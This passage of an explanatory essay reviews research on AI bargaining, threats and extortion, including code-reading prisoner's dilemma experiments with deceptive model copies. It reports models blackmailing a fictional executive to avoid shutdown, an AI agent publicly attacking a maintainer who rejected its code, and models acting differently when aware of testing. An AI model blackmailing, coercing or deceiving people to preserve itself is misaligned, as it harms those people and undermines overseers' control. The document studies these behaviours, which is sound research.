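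OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88 per cent correct after the researchers removed the comments and the informative class names. It still got 84 per cent right when they also replaced all the other names with meaningless strings, so it wasn't just recognizing famous strategies by name. Other models improved greatly when told to reason step by step. Mistral Small, for instance, went from 40 to 80 per cent on the original code. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict, which matters because Yudkowsky's rule for unfair offers requires such programs.

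An accuracy of 88 per cent would fall just short of the 92 per cent that refusers in the small game needed when four in five targets paid. Responses to threats may also be harder to predict than how a program treats an opponent that always cooperates. But these models are from 2025, and newer ones probably read code better.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi K2 play each other. In each of ten stages, both copies wrote programs, which played each other for ten rounds. The programs could read each other's code, and each copy could study its opponent's previous program before writing a new one. The researchers told some copies only to maximize their score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped.

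The experiments used the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. When one player takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. All three types generally did best when paired with a cooperative copy. The two non-cooperative types exploited cooperative copies only moderately, and the deceptive ones didn't do much better than their opponents.

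One deceptive copy wrote a program that listed its possible moves in the Coin Game, simulated a greedy reply to each and chose the move with the best result. The baron in Armstrong's story reasons similarly when he predicts how the countess will respond to his threat.

The programs read their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the copies found that simple programs that return cooperation for cooperation worked well without reading any code. Most later programs still reacted in some way to the opponent's previous program. The copies had learned from experience, which is possible when mistakes do little harm and the game continues, but a target facing a single devastating threat has no later stage in which to apply the lesson.

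Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated what would happen if more successful types became more common. In the Coin Game, copies told only to maximize their score took over the population. In the prisoner's dilemma, both a cooperative population and a deceptive one were stable, so transparency didn't guarantee a good outcome. They also cite an earlier experiment in which reinforcement learners that were transparent to each other failed to learn to cooperate.

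These games contain no clear counterpart to Alice's button. A player who threatens to defect in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma is threatening something it would do anyway. A test of extortion would have to give the programs an option that harms both sides. The researchers acknowledge that they studied only two-player games with perfectly visible code, and that Kimi K2 may have learned about prisoner's dilemma strategies from its training data.

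### Coordination and public declarations

Two agents that want to avoid a clash have to choose compatible policies, and models seem to do this poorly even when their interests don't conflict. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a benchmark that scores models on seven abilities across several games. Models generally did well on judgment, rationality and cooperation, but all except one scored low on coordination.

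In most games, a model that does poorly may have been unwilling to cooperate or may not have known how. The survey therefore also describes tests in which both players always want the same outcome, so any failure must come from a lack of skill. Bargaining, where the players' interests conflict, is even harder.

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) describes a simulation of 20 agents in which the model gpt-5-mini decides what an agent produces and whether it attacks others. The researchers compare the agents' public declarations with what the agents do next, without relying on the model's written reasoning.

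Comparisons of this kind could help separate bluffers from sincere threateners, but only when the target refuses. If the target gives in, nobody learns whether the threatener would have carried out its threat, so an experimenter would have to make some targets refuse.

### Blackmailing a fictional executive

The best-known experiments on threats by AI systems are Anthropic's 2025 tests. In one fictional scenario, a model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives* reports how often four of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

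| Model | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

The models often acknowledged the ethical problem in their written reasoning. Grok 3 Beta wrote that the plan was "risky and unethical" but might be the most effective way to force a delay.

These models threatened a person by email, which required no acausal reasoning. A CDT agent would do the same if it expected the threat to work. The models also had little to lose. If a model valued staying in operation at 100 and lost 1 by revealing the affair, the threat would be worth making at any chance of success above about 1 per cent.

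The results don't contradict the argument that updateless agents would refuse to give in to one another's threats. Under that argument, we should still expect threats against targets who seem likely to give in, and a frightened executive looks like such a target. He couldn't show the model that he was bound to a policy of refusal, and his decision wasn't linked to the model's. The tests therefore provide little evidence about two AI systems that can inspect each other or reason in similar ways.

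A more informative experiment would vary the target. If models threatened an executive much less often after learning that he had always refused blackmail, they would at least be responding to his policy. Experimenters could then replace him with another AI system whose code the model could read, and give the model a way to commit itself before the target replied.

The rates from 2025 are also out of date. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour in the original blackmail tests. The researchers caution that they deliberately searched for failures in their newer scenarios and often tailored details to particular models, so a difference in rates may partly reflect how well a scenario suits a model.

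In one reported incident outside the laboratory, a volunteer who maintained a software library rejected code from an autonomous AI agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. This was coercion, but it differs from the usual form of extortion because the agent did the harm first, so giving in might have prevented another attack but not that one.

### Reasoning about safer commitments

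According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of background material, although they help with some conceptual tasks. The Center describes this as an anecdotal impression.

The Center plans to test for several kinds of failure. A model might recommend a commitment, such as an irrevocable demand for 60 per cent of a resource, that rules out safe Pareto improvements. It might fail to suggest a safe Pareto improvement where one would clearly help, or misjudge whether a proposed change qualifies. It might also be overconfident about questions that experts still dispute, or make a high-stakes commitment without using the time and tools it has to look for alternatives.

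The tests would begin with ordinary conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents. The Center wants to focus on unambiguous mistakes, and *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives a rough guide to what should count as one. This focus makes sense because refusing a safe Pareto improvement can be reasonable. In Fearon's dispute, B sometimes did better by insisting on real wars, because simulated ones encouraged A to demand more.

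By the summer of 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk had published a brief report on its first tests and was building a benchmark of reasoning about these improvements. The center said a staff shortage was holding back the work.

### Predicting later systems

The Center expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining situations, and has doubts about how well evidence from current models will apply to future ones. Rare failures are hard to detect. If a model makes no reckless commitments in 20 independent trials, the true rate at which it makes them could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Experimenters would need about 300 trials without a reckless commitment to bring that limit below 1 per cent. A widely used system could bargain far more than 300 times, and a single clash might be disastrous.

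A model may also behave differently if it realizes it is being tested. Lynch and colleagues chose their main examples from runs in which the model didn't mention being tested, but they say this is far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness.

Another problem with tests of bargaining is that a capable system could benefit from what others learn about its results. A target that expects threateners to read its results has a reason to refuse every threat in the test, whatever it would do if the harm were real. A threatener likewise has a reason to appear willing to carry out its threats. Asking more questions can't remove this incentive. Experimenters would need to examine how the system makes decisions, and potential opponents would need to trust that they were facing the same system the experimenters had examined.
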